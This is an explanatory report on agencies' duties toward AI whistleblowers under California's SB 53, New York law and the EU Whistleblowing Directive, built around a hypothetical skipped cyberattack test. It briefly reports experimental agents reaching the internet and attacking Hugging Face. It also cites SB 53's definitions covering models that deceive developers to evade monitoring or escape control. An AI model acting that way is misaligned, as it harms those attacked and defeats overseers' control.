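# What Agencies Must Do When They Receive an AI Whistleblower Report

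## What a recipient agency is asked to do with a whistleblower report

A whistleblower report is information about a violation or danger that someone learned through work and gives to a public authority. A recipient agency is an authority that the law designates or permits to take such reports from people outside its own staff. Nuclear and financial regulators have handled these reports for decades, but authorities that oversee artificial intelligence (AI) are new to the work. The European Commission opened a channel for AI insiders in November 2025. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) (SB 53) protects certain employees of companies that build the AI models requiring the most computation when they report to the state's Attorney General. In September 2026, New York's attorney general invited AI workers to use her office's whistleblower portal, according to the local news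 article *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* (2026).

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, heads the state's Department of Justice. Only he can sue for the civil penalties in SB 53, and his office runs the state's whistleblower hotline. The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act against providers of general-purpose models, the kind used in chatbots and coding agents. Its enforcement powers began on 2 August 2026, and it sent its first formal requests for information three weeks later (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*).

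Two older American agencies serve as comparisons. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) regulates commercial nuclear power plants and thousands of other users of radioactive material. It calls a safety concern it receives an allegation, which its *Backgrounder on Allegations* defines as an assertion of impropriety or inadequacy "the validity of which has not been established". The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) polices American securities markets. It receives tens of thousands of tips, complaints and referrals a year, and pays some whistleblowers a share of the penalties their information helps it collect.

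### One report, from arrival to statistics

In a hypothetical case, an engineer in San Francisco tests models at a large AI developer. The company has published the safety framework that SB 53 requires, in which it promises to measure every new model's ability to carry out cyberattacks before staff use the model widely inside the company. In March, the company gives a new model to its programmers without running the test. The engineer has the test calendar, with the slot empty, and a message in which a manager writes that the test can wait. She writes to the Attorney General, although she has no evidence that the model is dangerous because nobody ran the test that might have produced it.

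*Receipt* occurs when the report reaches someone with authority to take it. Employees may have trouble identifying that person. Tech Policy Press' *California's New AI Law Misses the Mark on Whistleblower Protections* points out that SB 53 does not make clear whether a member of Congress counts as a "federal authority" to whom an employee may safely report. Another possible recipient is the state's Office of Emergency Services, which collects the companies' own incident reports. An employee who picks the wrong recipient may lose time and, in some cases, legal protection. The NRC addresses this problem by treating a report to any of its employees as a report to the agency, and whoever receives an allegation must promptly forward it to an Allegation Coordinator.

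An *acknowledgment* tells the whistleblower that the agency has received the report, without judging its merits. The AI Office promises one within seven working days (Pingen, 2026, *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*). Without it, a whistleblower cannot tell whether the report is under review or sitting in a spam folder, and may take on more risk by sending it again to more people. An acknowledgment sent to a work email is worse than none, because the employer may see it. The AI Office uses a secure inbox, where whistleblowers can follow a report's progress and answer questions while remaining anonymous, according to the European Commission.

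At *triage*, an official first sorts the report by credibility, seriousness, urgency and jurisdiction. The engineer's report is credible because it comes with documents, and it falls within the Attorney General's jurisdiction because a large developer that breaks its own framework violates SB 53. How serious it seems depends on the official's expertise. An official who knows the field may see that a hacking test matters a good deal for a model working on the company's own code, while one who doesn't will see only a scheduling lapse. *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53*, an analysis by the legal research institute LawAI, therefore urges that California's agencies get access to specialised expertise. California still has to settle much of this. *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, counts the triage of information about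 AI incidents among the early choices that will shape how the state handles AI risk for years.

*Follow-up* is everything an agency does to assess a report and deal with the problem. In EU law, the term includes closing the case. *Investigation* is the narrower task of gathering evidence, with legal powers where needed, to establish whether the report is true. Here the Attorney General would want the company's test records, and the company might not hand them over.

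California Attorney General Bonta's dispute with OpenAI gives some idea of how an investigation can proceed. In July 2026 experimental OpenAI agents reached the public internet and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for hosting AI models. Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served an investigative subpoena in late September, according to the California Department of Justice's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). By mid-November he had sued. The department's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen external communications, and refused to give details of all the incidents it knew about. CyberScoop asked OpenAI for comment, but its article *California sues OpenAI over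 AI agents’ summer hacking spree* (2026) included no reply.

If the allegations are right, a subpoena alone is of limited use to an agency, and an insider who can name the missing document helps a great deal. Investigators can then demand the March test calendar instead of "all records relating to safety". But if only six people have seen that calendar, the company can work out roughly who talked from the demand.

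The AI Office has stronger formal powers. The Commission can evaluate models itself, restrict their access to the market and impose fines of up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, according to *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026). Staffing is more likely to limit the office's work than a lack of legal authority. Its evaluation unit had 36 people when those powers took effect, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026).

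*Referral* passes a report to another body that has the power to deal with it. If the engineer had called the Attorney General's hotline, existing California law would have directed his office to refer the call to the appropriate authority "for review and possible investigation", in LawAI's words. Each body may then assume that the other is working on the matter, and every transfer adds people who know the engineer's name. AIWI, an organisation that supports AI insiders, reports in *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) that the AI Office has committed to sharing identifying information with third parties only with the whistleblower's consent. The NRC may also ask the licensee, the company that runs the plant, to review a concern. That can be quick, since the company knows its own equipment, but in the engineer's case it would mean asking the managers who skipped the test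 to report on their own conduct.

The agency gives *feedback* by telling the whistleblower what it has done or plans to do about the report, and why. The AI Office promises this within three months, or six in exceptional circumstances. The NRC notifies the person of its conclusions and sends a status update if its review takes longer than six months. An agency preparing a lawsuit has good reason to withhold some details, but it can easily use that reason to withhold everything. If the office's letter only assures the engineer that it takes her concerns seriously, she won't know whether anyone has asked for the calendar.

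*Closure* is the decision to end work on a report, with or without a finding. Suppose the company runs the test in May, the model does well, and the agency closes the file. The danger may have passed, but the company still broke its promise in March. The file should therefore record the report as *substantiated*, meaning that the agency found it true in whole or in part. "Closed, no action" could also mean that investigators disproved the report or that nobody opened it.

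The last task is *publication* of figures on reports and their outcomes. Starting in January 2027, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to publish an annual anonymized and aggregated summary of the covered-employee reports his office has reviewed. The office can therefore leave unread reports out of the count. In January 2026, LawAI knew of only two companies that met the law's definition of a frontier developer, and with so few, even a total can point to a particular employer or to the engineer who made the report.

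### Protection without a response

Nearly all the rights that SB 53 gives the engineer are against her employer. The company may not fire or punish her for reporting if she had reasonable cause to believe that her report disclosed a violation, and she can sue if it does. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel and send monthly updates to employees who use it. The act does not require the Attorney General to acknowledge her report, investigate it or reply to her.

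Many whistleblower statutes place duties on employers rather than on the agencies that receive reports, because they grew out of employment law. The whistleblower chapter of SB 53, for example, is in California's Labor Code. The EU's 2019 Whistleblowing Directive places duties on both. It forbids retaliation, and its Article 11 requires national authorities to acknowledge reports, follow them up and give feedback. Pingen notes that the Directive has covered reports of AI Act violations since 2 August 2026. New York's invitation to AI workers looks closer to the Californian pattern. *New York urges AI workers to report unsafe or illegal development practices* mentions confidentiality and anonymity, but no commitment to reply.

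Legislators have some good reasons to leave the agency's response open. They cannot know in advance how many reports will come or how good they will be, and a duty to investigate each one would let any sender decide how the agency's staff spend their time. But whistleblower protection only helps the report reach the agency. The engineer risks her career so that somebody will check the model, and a right to compensation for being fired does not require anyone to check it.

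Suppose instead that the company had run the test, the model had performed alarmingly, and the framework had still allowed its use. SB 53 would still protect her if she had reasonable cause to believe that a catastrophic risk posed a specific and substantial danger to the public. But the company would have broken no promise for her to report, and LawAI observes that the Attorney General "has no clear mandate to intervene in the absence of a legal violation".

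### Four strengths of obligation

Where an agency does owe a response, a good test of the obligation is what happens if the agency ignores it.

The strongest kind of duty is a statutory one that a court can enforce. Under American freedom-of-information law, for example, if an agency ignores a person's request, that person can sue, and a judge can order the agency to release the records. Such duties work best when they are specific, because a judge can easily tell whether an agency sent an acknowledgment within seven days, but it is much harder to tell whether the agency investigated well enough.

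A statutory duty without a remedy is binding, but the statute gives nobody a way to enforce it. For example, SB 53 requires the Attorney General to produce a yearly account, but it sets no consequence for a missing or empty one and names no one who may complain about it. A litigant might seek the general writ that California courts use to compel officials to perform plain duties. That could get the account produced, but it would not get the engineer's own report investigated, because SB 53 does not require the Attorney General to investigate it. Similarly, the Office of Emergency Services "shall" review incident reports from developers but "may" review those from members of the public, so the act requires it to review only the developers' reports.

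An internal rule binds an agency's staff through their management, and the agency can rewrite it. The NRC handles allegations largely under one such rule, Management Directive 8.8, which contains its guidance for tracking and resolving them. A supervisor can discipline an employee who ignores an internal rule, and an inspector general can criticise the agency when that happens, but the worker who raised the concern will generally have no claim in court.

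A published promise has even less legal force. The AI Office's response times are in this category because Article 11 addresses national authorities and the AI Office is an EU body. AIWI praises the AI Office's confidentiality commitments but describes them as voluntary and says it cannot verify them in practice. AIWI also helped draft the channel's policies, so its praise is not fully independent. If the AI Office did not respond within the promised three months, the engineer could complain to the European Ombudsman, who examines maladministration in EU bodies but cannot issue binding orders.

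An agency that consistently follows a detailed internal rule may serve the engineer better than one that owes her a vague duty under a statute. SB 53 is a statute but gives her no date. The AI Office's promise is the weakest in legal form, but it sets deadlines in days and months, so anyone can see when the office misses one.

### What the SEC and the NRC can teach, and where they mislead

AI agencies' whistleblower channels are too new to show how they handle large numbers of reports, so it is worth studying the two older American systems, which represent opposite extremes of the problem.

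The SEC receives a very large number of tips, and their quality varies widely. Anyone can send one, and the prospect of a reward encourages people to try, so an accountant's spreadsheets arrive alongside complaints from people with a grudge against their broker. AI authorities could face a similar problem. The AI Office accepts reports from contractors and shareholders as well as employees, and it runs a separate tool for complaints about AI systems. Securities and AI reporting also overlap, because according to AIWI, American insiders may qualify for SEC protection if their information shows that an AI company materially misled its shareholders.

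The comparison is weaker when an agency has to judge a tip. Securities fraud leaves a trail of money and statements, the SEC has about ninety years of law on what counts as a material falsehood, and the harm has usually happened by the time a tip arrives. The engineer, by contrast, is reporting a missing measurement. Nobody knows whether harm will follow, and if it is catastrophic, money recovered from the company afterwards would not undo it.

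The NRC handles reports more like hers. It receives fewer concerns, many of them technical, from people who know one part of a plant better than any inspector does. When a nuclear worker reports a skipped inspection or an engineer reports a skipped model test, someone has to decide how much the omission matters.

But the NRC puts that question to companies that need its licence to operate, and it can check the answer against technical requirements that it wrote. SB 53 requires no licence. The standard for judging the engineer's report is a framework that her employer wrote and may revise, provided that it publishes any material change, with a justification, within 30 days. The NRC aims to finish its simpler evaluations within six months. That is a short time in the life of a reactor, but an AI developer may have replaced the model in question by then.

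## What California and other American AI laws require of agencies

### Who may report what, and to whom

SB 53 separately protects covered employees, meaning employees of a frontier developer who are responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Those incidents include deaths, injuries or property losses after someone steals or tampers with a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), and deaths or injuries after a developer loses control of a model. They also include cases in which a model deceives its developer to evade monitoring, outside a test, in a way that makes a catastrophe materially more likely. The engineer in San Francisco probably qualifies because she measures models' ability to carry out cyberattacks. LawAI expects that a court may have to decide how broadly the definition applies, since it could be read to cover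 anyone who works on information security or only part of a company's safety team.

A covered employee may report a violation of the act, or a danger from a catastrophic risk even if the company has broken no law. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do so by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, by carrying out a cyberattack or a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by evading the control of its developer or user.

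Outside the company, she may take either kind of report to "the Attorney General" or "a federal authority". Tech Policy Press complains that "the Attorney General" could mean California's or that of the United States. The rest of the act strongly suggests California's, since it lets covered employees use a hotline that the state's Attorney General runs and requires the Attorney General to send the state Legislature a yearly summary of their reports. The act does not define "federal authority", and LawAI notes that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. California cannot order a federal agency to investigate, so any duty the agency owes the engineer must come from federal law or the agency's own rules.

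Her colleagues rely on California's general whistleblower statute, section 1102.5 of the Labor Code, which protects any employee who reports a violation of law to a government or law enforcement agency. A programmer who saw the empty slot in the test calendar could report it to the Attorney General, the Office of Emergency Services or another public agency. The statute would not protect him if he feared a catastrophe but could not point to a broken law. Contractors generally have neither protection. *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), by the California Assembly Committee on Appropriations, shows that the July 2025 version of SB 53 covered them. Legislators removed them in September after objections to the bill.

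### What the Attorney General owes the sender

SB 53 itself requires very little of the Attorney General's office once it receives the engineer's report. If the office reviews the report, it must count it in the yearly summary, and before sharing the report with anyone else, it must "strongly consider" certain risks. SB 53 doesn't require the office to acknowledge the report, investigate it or reply, and so sets no deadlines for doing so.

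The legislators required the Office of Emergency Services to review developers' incident reports, so they knew how to write a duty of this kind. The July version of the bill would have sent both incident reports and whistleblower reports to the Attorney General. The Appropriations Committee's summary of that version lists a duty for him to review the incident reports but no matching duty for whistleblower reports.

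Outsiders will find it hard to learn how the office treats a report. SB 53 exempts covered employees' reports from the California Public Records Act, which lets people request state documents. The California Legislature says disclosing the reports could endanger the public or hamper officials' response to an incident. That is a fair reason to withhold the reports themselves, but a weaker one for withholding the date somebody opened one. The exemption does not mention the office's records of its own work, though investigators usually have other legal grounds for withholding those.

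SB 1047, an earlier California bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let the Attorney General or the state's Labor Commissioner publicly release complaints in some circumstances, according to Kohn, Kohn & Colapinto's *Proposed California AI Bill Contains Whistleblower Provisions*. SB 53 lets the Attorney General pass reports on, but it lists only public bodies and officials as recipients.

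### What the company owes the same employee

If the engineer had used her employer's internal channel, the company would have had to update her every month on the status of its investigation and the actions it had taken in response. This requirement applies to large frontier developers, meaning those whose group has annual revenue above $500 million. At least once a quarter, these companies must also share the reports and their responses with their officers and directors, except anyone accused of wrongdoing in the report.

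The act does not separately order the company to investigate, but having to describe its investigation every month makes it hard for the company not to conduct one. The first update also serves as an acknowledgment of the report. Because a company could send the same uninformative update every month, the quarterly sharing may matter more. It brings the complaint to people who can overrule the manager who skipped the test, and who may later have to explain why they did not. LawAI sees this sharing as a check on the reporting channel itself. It also argues that monthly updates help an employee decide whether to take the matter outside the company.

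Suppose the engineer reports internally in April, receives three updates with little detail, and goes to the Attorney General in July. SB 53 requires the company to keep updating her, but it does not require the Attorney General's office to write to her.

The employee also has better means of enforcing the company's duties than the state's. The act allows lawsuits over violations of the section that creates the internal channel, but she has no similar action against the state. A court can award her attorney's fees, and it must grant appropriate injunctive relief if she shows reasonable cause to believe that a violation has occurred. That wording seems broad enough to cover a company that sends no updates, though its drafters evidently had retaliation in mind.

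The state can reasonably give whistleblowers shorter updates than a company does, and perhaps less frequent ones. A company that tells its own employee about an internal inquiry reveals little that it would not have to tell her anyway, while an official who describes an investigation to an insider every month may damage a future case. That risk does not justify the missing acknowledgment, because acknowledging a report would reveal nothing about the investigation.

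### The hotline and its duty to refer

SB 53 also lets covered employees report through the whistleblower hotline established by section 1102.7 of the Labor Code. The section's text, as reproduced in Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1102.7*, dates from January 2004. It requires the Attorney General to maintain a hotline for people with information about possible violations of state or federal law, or about a company's breach of its fiduciary responsibility to shareholders, investors or employees. He must refer calls to the appropriate authority, and he or that authority must keep the caller's information confidential during the initial review. LawAI overlooks this rule when it writes that the Attorney General's channel has no confidentiality requirements. A call alone cannot begin the limitations period, the time allowed for bringing a case.

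This duty to refer is the closest California law comes to requiring a response to an individual AI whistleblower, but it is easy to satisfy. Read literally, the section covers only calls, so it does not help the engineer, who wrote. It sets no deadline for the referral. The authority that receives the call may decide not to investigate, and nobody has to tell the caller where the call went. The rule on limitation periods also removes some of the pressure on officials to act quickly, because a tip left unheard for a year would not by itself use up any of the state's time to sue.

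Legislators in the early 2000s designed the Attorney General's whistleblower hotline to route calls to the appropriate authority. That works when a caller reports unpaid wages, because an agency exists to handle them. For a violation of SB 53, the appropriate authority is the Attorney General, who alone can sue for the act's civil penalties, so the hotline would refer the call to his own lawyers. Calls about a catastrophic risk that breaks no law are harder to route, because Section 1102.7 mentions only violations and breaches of fiduciary responsibility. SB 53 allows covered employees to report catastrophic risks through the hotline as well, but it does not specify where those calls should go.

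People who called the California Attorney General's whistleblower line in 2010 heard a recording, according to the blog post *Dropping a Dime in California* (2010). It began by encouraging employees to notify an appropriate government agency, although callers had already contacted one. The office may well answer differently now, but the number is the same. The California Department of Industrial Relations prints it in an official notice for workers and states there that the Attorney General will refer the call.

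SB 53 lets the Attorney General decide whether to create a separate form or procedure for AI reports. The state's online form connected with the act belongs to the Department of Technology, which advises the Legislature on whether to update definitions such as "frontier model". The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* asks people not to put confidential or proprietary information in the form. A whistleblower who mistook it for a reporting channel would be sending the report to the wrong department and going against that department's instructions.

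### Why company reports go to a different office

Developers must report a critical safety incident to the Office of Emergency Services, the state's disaster agency, within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as a law enforcement agency, within 24 hours. Large developers also send the office confidential summaries of their assessments of catastrophic risk from models used inside the company, normally every three months. The act requires the office to set up a mechanism for incident reports, which must include the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. The act gives the Attorney General no such instructions for whistleblower reports.

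Incident reports and whistleblower reports go to different offices because of a late change to the bill. In July 2025, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection described an incident-reporting system that the Attorney General would run. Amendments of 5 September moved that system to the Office of Emergency Services but left whistleblower reports with the Attorney General. The committee's later analysis, *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), records the new arrangement but gives no reason for it.

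A plausible reason is that each kind of report went to an office that already did similar work. The Office of Emergency Services contains the California Cybersecurity Integration Center, which the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025) describes as the central hub of the state government's cybersecurity activities. The Attorney General had a hotline and lawyers who could sue over violations. The arrangement makes sense for each office separately, but it divides information an investigator would want to see together.

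The division matters more because, as LawAI points out, companies need not tell the Office of Emergency Services about a specific and substantial danger that has not yet hurt anyone. Nearly all the critical safety incidents they must report involve harm that has already happened. Companies' own quarterly summaries may reveal some of these dangers, but an insider may be the state's only independent source. SB 53 does not protect her if she reports a catastrophic risk to the Office of Emergency Services, even though that office collects the state's information on AI safety. LawAI calls this division "perhaps unusual" and adds that employees can still report violations of law to the office under the general whistleblower statute.

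SB 53 allows, but does not require, either office to send incident reports and covered employees' reports to the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or appropriate state agencies. Before sending a report, the office must strongly consider any risks to trade secrets, public safety, a developer's cybersecurity or national security. The law does not include the employee's confidentiality in that list.

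If an employee tells the Attorney General that her company concealed an incident, the obvious first step is to find out whether the company reported it to the Office of Emergency Services. The Attorney General's lawyers would have to ask that office, and the act sets no deadline for an answer. The problem is worse in the other direction, because an analyst there who reads a company's reassuring account of an incident will not know that an insider has given the Attorney General a different one unless someone in the Attorney General's office decides to mention it.

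### LawAI's criticism and the supporters' case

LawAI's main complaint about these arrangements is that "it is unclear what consequences these reports will entail". It notes that the Attorney General has no clear mandate over lawful conduct and that the Office of Emergency Services has no clear power to make a company change its behaviour. This criticism is weaker in the engineer's case, because her company violated the act. It is much stronger when a company fully follows its framework and an employee still believes that its model could help somebody build a weapon.

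Supporters of the bill had presented reports of this second kind as one of its merits. Secure AI Project, one of the bill's sponsors, and a coalition of advocacy groups did so in a statement that the California Office of Senate Floor Analyses reproduced in September 2025. They relied on the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, written by an expert group that Newsom set up after vetoing SB 1047. The report had warned that conduct may clearly pose a risk, and violate a company's policies, without violating any existing law. The groups argued that SB 53 addressed this gap by letting employees report evidence of catastrophic risk to government authorities with protection against retaliation. The Senate's analysts added that whistleblowers "often represent the last line of defense" when companies put profit before public welfare.

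These arguments came months before LawAI's analysis, so they are not replies to it. They explain why an employee should be free to make such a report, but they don't cover what happens after an official receives it. The office of the bill's author, Senator Scott Wiener, likewise said that the bill "strengthens whistleblower protections".

Supporters could still answer LawAI by pointing to the act's stated purpose. In its findings, the California Legislature calls whistleblower protections a key instrument for increasing transparency, and it expects safety to depend partly on developers taking due care. On this view, a report is useful once it informs officials, whether or not anyone sues. The Attorney General could send a report about a lawful but alarming model to the Governor, or to legislators who could change the law. A credible warning to the Governor might well worry a company more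 than a civil penalty capped at $1 million per violation. This is a reasonable defence of leaving open what happens after a report is read. It does less to justify leaving open whether anyone reads it, because someone must read a report before deciding to forward it.

### Who would read the reports

California's Department of Justice told legislators in 2025 that it could not absorb the cost of SB 53. It wanted about $2 million a year for outside consultants and eight staff in its Consumer Protection Section, including attorneys, analysts, IT specialists and legal secretaries. The Assembly Committee on Appropriations, which reported these figures, also found it unclear which agency would enforce the bill's protections against retaliation, and said the Labor Commissioner might face costs as well.

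The Governor's budget for 2026–27 again proposed eight positions for the department, with $2.2 million in the first year and $2.1 million a year after that. It also proposed two positions and $618,000 for the Office of Emergency Services. The California Senate Committee on Budget and Fiscal Review's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026) recommended approving both requests, as did the California State Assembly's *2026-27 Assembly Democratic Budget Plan*.

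The department made its original estimate when it expected to handle the companies' incident reports. It has since lost that work but asked for the same number of people, which could leave them more time for whistleblowers. But the eight positions cover everything the department does under SB 53, including litigation, and the budget documents reserve none of them for reading employees' reports. The 2025 list of occupations includes no AI researchers, so the consultants may have to judge whether a skipped cyberattack test matters.

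Another California bill, SB 69, would require the Attorney General to build up AI expertise inside the department. The department estimated that this would take 28 staff and $7 million a year, according to a fiscal analysis for the California Legislature. Those staff would also work on subjects such as civil rights, so the estimate doesn't show what SB 53 needs, but it does suggest that the department considers eight people well short of a full AI programme. The bill passed the Senate in May 2025, and Plural Policy's *SB 69* (2025) showed it still awaiting passage in the Assembly that December.

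### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, mainly covers what large AI developers must publish and report to the state. The state's general whistleblower law is more useful to an employee who wants to report a danger. LawAI considers it broader than California's because it covers contractors and dangers that break no law, and a threat of significant harm to one person can be enough. An AI tester in New York would therefore not have to estimate whether a model might kill 50 people before deciding whether she could safely report it. But like SB 53, the general law restricts what employers may do to her, not what an agency must do with her report. The state attorney general invited AI workers to come forward but made no promise about how their reports would be handled.

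Senator Charles Grassley, a Republican from Iowa, proposed the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with support from both parties. According to Tech Policy Press, the bill would protect current and former employees and independent contractors who report an AI security vulnerability or violation in good faith, without making them prove that anyone broke the law. It would also void agreements that force retaliation claims into private arbitration. These terms are more generous to employees than SB 53's and would cover people the California law leaves out. None of the provisions Tech Policy Press describes would require a federal agency to acknowledge a report, investigate it or tell the whistleblower the result.

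## European deadlines for acknowledgment, follow-up and feedback

SB 53 sets no deadline for the Attorney General to answer the engineer. The European Union's Whistleblowing Directive, formally *Directive (EU) 2019/1937 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2019), sets several deadlines for national authorities. A directive requires the EU's member states to achieve a result, and each state then passes its own law to do so, a step called transposition. A whistleblower in Germany therefore relies on German law, which must meet the Directive's minimum requirements.

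Few of these rights would help an engineer in San Francisco. Koivula and Koch explain in a 2025 guide for the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website that protection depends on whether EU law governs the working relationship. Suppose a colleague of hers in the company's Berlin office, on a German contract, has seen the same empty slot in the test calendar.

### What Article 11 requires

Article 11 requires each member state to designate authorities to receive reports and to give them "adequate resources". The Directive does not define "adequate", for example by setting a minimum number of staff or a budget. Article 12 requires the staff who handle reports to have specific training in doing so. Neither article requires expertise in the subject of the reports, so an authority could comply with both even if its staff knew whistleblowing law well but had never seen a model evaluation.

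The authority must acknowledge a report promptly, and no later than seven days after receiving it. It need not do so if the whistleblower has explicitly asked it not to, or if it reasonably believes that an acknowledgment would jeopardise the protection of the whistleblower's identity. The second exception would cover someone who left only a work email address.

The authority must also "diligently follow up" on the report. Article 5 defines follow-up as any action to assess the accuracy of the allegations and, where relevant, to address the breach, including an internal enquiry, a prosecution or "the closure of the procedure". An authority can comply without investigating, provided that it assesses the report before closing it. The Directive doesn't define "diligently". A court could easily find that an authority had failed in this duty if it never opened the file. It would be harder for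 the court to find a failure if an official had read the Berlin colleague's report, concluded that the missing test was a scheduling problem and closed the case.

Feedback is due within a reasonable time of no more than three months, or six "in duly justified cases". Koivula and Koch link the longer period to the nature and complexity of the subject, which would fit many reports about AI models. Under Article 5, feedback must include the action the authority has taken or plans to take, and the grounds for it. Officials could meet this requirement by writing that they plan to request the company's test records because the company committed to a test in its framework, but not by only thanking the whistleblower for the report. Because planned action counts, the authority must reply by the deadline, but the deadline doesn't limit how long it may take to deal with the problem.

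Article 11 separately requires the authority to communicate the final outcome of any investigation triggered by the report, following procedures in national law, but sets no deadline for doing so.

An authority that lacks the power to deal with a breach must pass the report to the competent authority, securely and within a reasonable time, and tell the whistleblower without delay that it has done so. California's hotline must also refer calls, but nobody has to tell the caller. The European duty covers only transfers to national authorities, because Article 5 defines a competent authority as a national one. A separate clause covers sending information to EU bodies, but it applies only where EU or national law provides for the transfer, and it does not mention informing the whistleblower. Since the AI Office enforces the rules on general-purpose models, this weaker clause would probably govern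 the transfer of the Berlin colleague's report. The German authority would still owe him feedback, which ought to include the fact that it had sent his report to Brussels.

### Minor, repetitive and urgent reports

Article 11 lets member states relax these duties in three ways. One is to let an authority close a report about a breach that is "clearly minor" after properly assessing it. The authority must then give the whistleblower its decision and the reasons. If an official wrongly classed the missing test as minor, the colleague could at least see the mistake from the reasons and send a better explanation.

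States may also let authorities close repetitive reports that add no meaningful new information to an earlier one, but the authority must again notify the reporter and give its reasons. The authority must already have finished its work on the earlier report, so if five employees report the same skipped test in one week, it cannot use this option to close four of the reports while the fifth is open. New legal or factual circumstances can justify looking again, for example if the company skips the test for its next model too.

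When many reports arrive at once, states may let authorities deal with serious breaches first, but the feedback deadline still applies to the other reports. An authority under pressure could meet the deadline by telling the other whistleblowers that it plans to assess their reports later, and why. This would meet the definition of feedback, but it would be unlikely to satisfy the people waiting.

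### What a missed deadline triggers

The Directive requires penalties for anyone who hinders reporting, retaliates, brings vexatious proceedings against a whistleblower or reveals a whistleblower's identity, but not for an authority that misses a deadline. A whistleblower might find a remedy in national administrative law, and the Commission can take a member state to court over a defective statute. The Directive itself addresses unresponsive authorities in Article 15, which deals with going public.

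A person who takes information straight to the public is protected only in limited circumstances. Article 15 also protects someone who goes public after reporting to an authority, if "no appropriate action was taken" within the three or six months allowed for feedback. An authority's failure to acknowledge the report within seven days does not trigger this protection.

The condition concerns action, so a missing letter is not quite enough to meet it. If the authority writes to the Berlin colleague on time but does nothing appropriate about the report, he may still gain protection for going public. His position is more worrying if the authority acts without telling him. Suppose he hears nothing for six months and gives the test calendar to a newspaper, and it then emerges that officials had been questioning the company since the second month. Elsewhere in Article 15, a whistleblower needs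 only "reasonable grounds to believe" that the conditions for going public exist, but the clause on missed deadlines lacks those words. A court might well read the clause generously because the authority's silence caused his mistake, but he would be risking his job by relying on that.

The whistleblower may not know which deadline applies, because Article 11 does not expressly require an authority to announce that it is taking six months instead of three.

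He would not have to wait if he had reasonable grounds to believe that the breach might constitute an imminent or manifest danger to the public interest, such as a risk of irreversible damage. The same is true if an authority is unlikely to deal with the breach effectively, for instance because someone may destroy the evidence. A tester who has watched a model give working instructions for a weapon has a good case for the first exception, and a stronger one than somebody who knows only that a test did not happen.

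Article 15 is an indirect way to make authorities act. It puts pressure on them only if a whistleblower is willing to go public, and the whistleblower bears most of the risk.

### Twenty-seven national versions

Member states had until 17 December 2021 to transpose the Directive. Only three had notified complete measures by then, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2024)269* (2024), and the Commission opened proceedings against the other 24. The EU's Court of Justice later fined six states for the delay (Nowers, *Six Years, Three Reports, One Verdict*, 2026). All 27 states now have a law transposing the Directive.

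The Commission's 2024 review compared the text of these laws with the Directive but did not cover how authorities applied them. It found that about half of the member states had incorrectly transposed the duty to pass a report to the competent authority. Some placed the duty only on certain authorities. Others left out the requirement to transfer the report securely and within a reasonable time, or the requirement to inform the whistleblower promptly. One state excluded follow-up on breaches more than two years old. A few did not make sufficiently clear which authorities were competent, which leaves a whistleblower unsure which authority's seven-day deadline applies.

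Anonymous whistleblowers have even less assurance, because the Directive lets each state decide whether its authorities must accept their reports. About half of the national laws regulated anonymous reports, and most of those required authorities to accept and follow up on them. The Commission stressed that states that impose this duty must treat anonymous reports like any others, but a few states made exceptions to acknowledgment, feedback or follow-up.

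Germany and Ireland receive reports differently. Germany's Federal Office of Justice hosts a central reporting office, which advises people before they report and can forward information to the responsible authority. In Ireland, a whistleblower may go directly to the Office of the Protected Disclosures Commissioner or to a "prescribed person", a public body or regulator designated to receive disclosures about its own field. The German office is easier to find, but it will likely have to transfer reports about specialised subjects, and many states regulated such transfers badly. The Irish system can get a report to an expert on the first day if an expert body exists. When Koivula and Koch wrote, Ireland had not designated a prescribed person for AI, so an AI tester in Dublin would have had to start with a general office, as a tester in Berlin would.

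There is less evidence about practice than about legal texts. Nowers summarises a 2026 Transparency International report, which found that many authorities were fragmented and under-resourced and that few formally recognised whistleblower reports were going through the system. She also describes the VoiceGuard project's interviews with 16 whistleblowers across six member states. In Luxembourg, 80% of respondents felt that their report was handled professionally, and the results elsewhere were much worse, but the Luxembourg figure is based on only a handful of people. The European Economic and Social Committee, an EU advisory body, visited five countries. Its *Evaluation of the Whistle-blower Protection Directive* found that transposition had generally strengthened reporting channels but that major gaps remained in implementation.

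The Commission has been stricter about late laws than about faulty ones. The EU Whistleblowing Monitor's *Tracking Implementation of EU Directive 2019/1937* (2026) considered none of the 27 national laws fully compliant, and reported that as of April 2026 the Commission had taken no enforcement action over the content of any of them. The Commission also missed the Directive's deadline of 17 December 2025 for its own evaluation of the national laws' impact. On 27 November 2026, experts from the member states were still discussing preliminary findings of the study behind that evaluation, according to *V Bruslju o izvajanju evropske direktive o zaščiti prijaviteljev*, a notice from Slovenia's anti-corruption commission (Komisija za preprečevanje korupcije).

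### The AI Office's tool and what changed in August 2026

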